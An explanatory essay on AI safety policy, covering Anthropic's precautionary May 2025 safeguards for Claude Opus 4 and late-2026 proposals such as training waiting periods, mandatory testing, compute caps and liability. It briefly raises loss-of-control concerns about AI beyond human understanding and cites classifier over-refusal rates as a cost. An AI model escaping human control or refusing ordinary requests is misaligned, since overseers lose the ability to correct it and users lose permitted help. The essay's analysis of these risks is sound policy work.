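### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic had to apply precaution to the release of its new model, Claude Opus 4. Its policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for every earlier model.

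One reason was a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. This was worrying, but someone with a written plan would still have to do much more to get a weapon.

Anthropic applied stronger safeguards here because tests had not ruled out that the model was dangerous, whereas most if-then commitments require them once tests show that a model is dangerous. It called the decision precautionary and provisional, and released the model with two sets of protections. Filters checked conversations as they happened and blocked help with such weapons. More than 100 security controls made the model's parameters harder to steal, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems.

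The clearest figures on the burden of using the filters come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested a prototype. It made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about one in 260, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Both burdens later fell. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an early 2026 paper on an improved version, reports a refusal rate of 0.05%. The figures leave out security work and staff time, which may have been a greater burden.

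It is still unclear whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the filters, because the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models was too small to settle the question. The decision to use them looks reasonable either way. Anthropic could have relaxed them if later tests had cleared the model, and using them taught the company how to build cheaper filters before it had stronger models to protect.

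The decision also required a lot of understanding. Anthropic had already named the hazard, written a threshold, and run tests that could in principle have cleared the model. A rule of "apply safeguards unless we can rule the danger out" doesn't cover a hazard that is missing from the policy.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for limits on their own industry within hours of each other. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that a similar round of appeals in September had led to a voluntary accord at the White House but no new laws.

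#### A waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlines a law to slow development instead. The most novel part concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then build still better ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

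Under this proposal, an official would have to judge whether the new model is significantly more capable than the last, but would not need to know how it might cause harm.

The drawback of a waiting period is that it may not slow development much, because a company can keep using its previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses 10 days. Twelve such waits would delay it by 120 days. The 20% is invented, but the total is close to the estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used a computer model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper also found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

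Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's own estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, these estimated delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei had hoped in September to gain.

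#### Testing and the power to block

Amodei also wants government agencies, or outside organisations they license, to run mandatory tests, and he wants evaluators inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if it judged the risk to the public unacceptable.

The embedded evaluators need the least prior knowledge, because they can report whatever they find. Testing requires more, because someone has to decide what to test for. Using the power to block requires the most, because an official has to judge how large a risk is and defend that judgement against a company with billions of dollars at stake.

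Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that no one knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. In Westover's view, officials who had to rule on such cases now would be judging vague arguments under pressure to say yes, and would approve dangerous models. Westover also points out that a rule about releases offers no protection if someone steals an unreleased model.

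Westover would start with cruder limits, such as a six-month version of the waiting period, and use the time gained to develop better risk assessment. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests another limit, a cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and auditors would check these disclosures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid, self-reinforcing phase of progress by a year. Auditors can measure computing power without understanding what a model might do, but the cap, like other general safeguards, would slow harmless research along with dangerous research.

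Lifland shares the doubts about risk assessment but still wants the government to have the power to block AI products. Somebody has to make these decisions, and at present companies judge their own products.

#### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release, partly because their risks may be "less understood". However, tests are best at measuring hazards that somebody has already identified. Government experts could help identify them, since they may know of secret threats.

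Microsoft also proposes that legislators create powers before anyone needs them. A government would start by demanding more information or tests, then impose restrictions, such as limits on computing power, if the danger grew. Legislators could write such a law with little understanding of any particular hazard, but a government would need to understand much more to use it well.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new step. VandeHei and Allen report that the two men fear people might be unable to control even an AI with the right goals if it were far beyond human understanding. However, Westover thinks nobody can yet provide the kind of proof the proposal calls for.

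#### A compact between governments

The UK will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
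- The public can be confident that AI does good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Developers could start on the second and third now, but nobody knows how to guarantee the result the first describes. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in today's methods for making AI safe, and says nobody has reliably shown that these methods would still work on stronger models. A country that signed the compact would in effect be promising to support research as well as enforce rules.

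#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that large companies can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but the makers of many small, custom models cannot. If an assessment cost $5 million, it would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

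Some supporters of regulation have similar suspicions. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it foolish to say that no regulation is needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic issued an earlier warning days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public.

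A company's motive doesn't show whether its proposal would work. The argument about fixed costs is more useful because it depends on which companies the law covers, and legislators can control that. Microsoft's mandatory tests would apply only to models that define the frontier, which few start-ups build. But this would exempt small models, which also worry safety advocates, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

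Sacks prefers to rely on product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Companies would pay for the harm their products cause and would decide how to avoid it. The advantage is that nobody in government would have to understand a hazard in advance. But a court would have to work out afterwards what caused the harm, and a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth. Some of the loss-of-control scenarios that Apollo Research reviewed would cost more than any company could pay.

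Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and says that obeying the regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes much else in the plan but agrees with this part.

### Choosing a measure that may prove wrong

If people cannot tell whether a hazard is real, they can still ask how much they would lose by being wrong. Suppose a hazard would cause $1 billion of harm a year if real, a safeguard would prevent all of it for $50 million a year, and a two-year study will settle whether the hazard exists. The table gives the expected cost of the harm and the safeguard combined over ten years. All the numbers are invented.

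| Policy | Hazard 10% likely to be real | Hazard 1% likely to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the study, then act if the hazard is real | $240 million | $24 million |
| Act now, and stop if the hazard proves unreal | $140 million | $104 million |
| Act now, with no way to stop | $500 million | $500 million |

Acting now is better than waiting if the safeguard is reversible and the hazard is more than 5% likely to be real. The threshold rises to about 21% if the safeguard is permanent. If using the safeguard also helped researchers finish the study in one year, the cost of acting now on a hazard that is 10% likely to be real would fall from $140 million to $95 million.

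The next table applies the same considerations to the measures discussed above.

| Measure | Reversibility | Cost if the hazard proves unreal | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reports and incident reports | High | Staff time and some legal exposure | A lot, if companies are candid |
| Evaluators inside companies | High | Low, apart from the risk of leaks | A lot, including on unlisted hazards |
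| Government tests before release | Fairly high, though agencies tend to last | Later releases, and fees that hurt small companies most | A lot on the hazards tested |
| Filters like those of May 2025 | High | Refused requests and extra computing power | Records of attempted misuse |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | High, since each wait ends by itself | Slightly slower research | Little, unless testers use the time |
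| Cap on capabilities research | Fairly high | Perhaps a year's delay in AI's benefits | Audited data on computing power |
| Backups and other resilience | Rarely matters | Low, since they help against other threats | Little about AI |
| A halt to development | Disputed | Very high | Little about more capable models |

The ratings are rough, and the one for a halt is the most contested. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) considers it very unlikely that a world that stopped AI would go an extremely long time without restarting it, because people would not forget something so useful. wolajacy replies in effect that recent progress has depended on a surge of investment, and that frightened investors might not return. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position. These claims are compatible,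 since investment could collapse for ten years and still recover. Whether someone considers a ten-year collapse reversible depends on how much they expect to gain from AI in that time.

Doing nothing can also have irreversible results, for instance if a company publishes a dangerous model's parameters in the meantime. The invented example assumes that society survives two years of harm and can then act on the study. That assumption would be false for a hazard whose first accident is a catastrophe. For such hazards, waiting needs as much justification as a permanent ban.

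Restrictions can also reduce the evidence available. Westover warns that if officials block models that look dangerous, companies have less reason to run tests that might reveal danger. Legislators could offset this by pairing restrictions with measures that produce evidence. For example, embedded evaluators could use a 60-day wait to study a finished model for several times as long as most outside testers now get.

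An expiry date would make most of these measures easier to reverse. A legislature might adopt the waiting period for two years and require a new vote to renew it. By then, evaluators should have learned something from the models they studied. But the rule might lapse because companies lobbied against it, regardless of what the evaluators had found.
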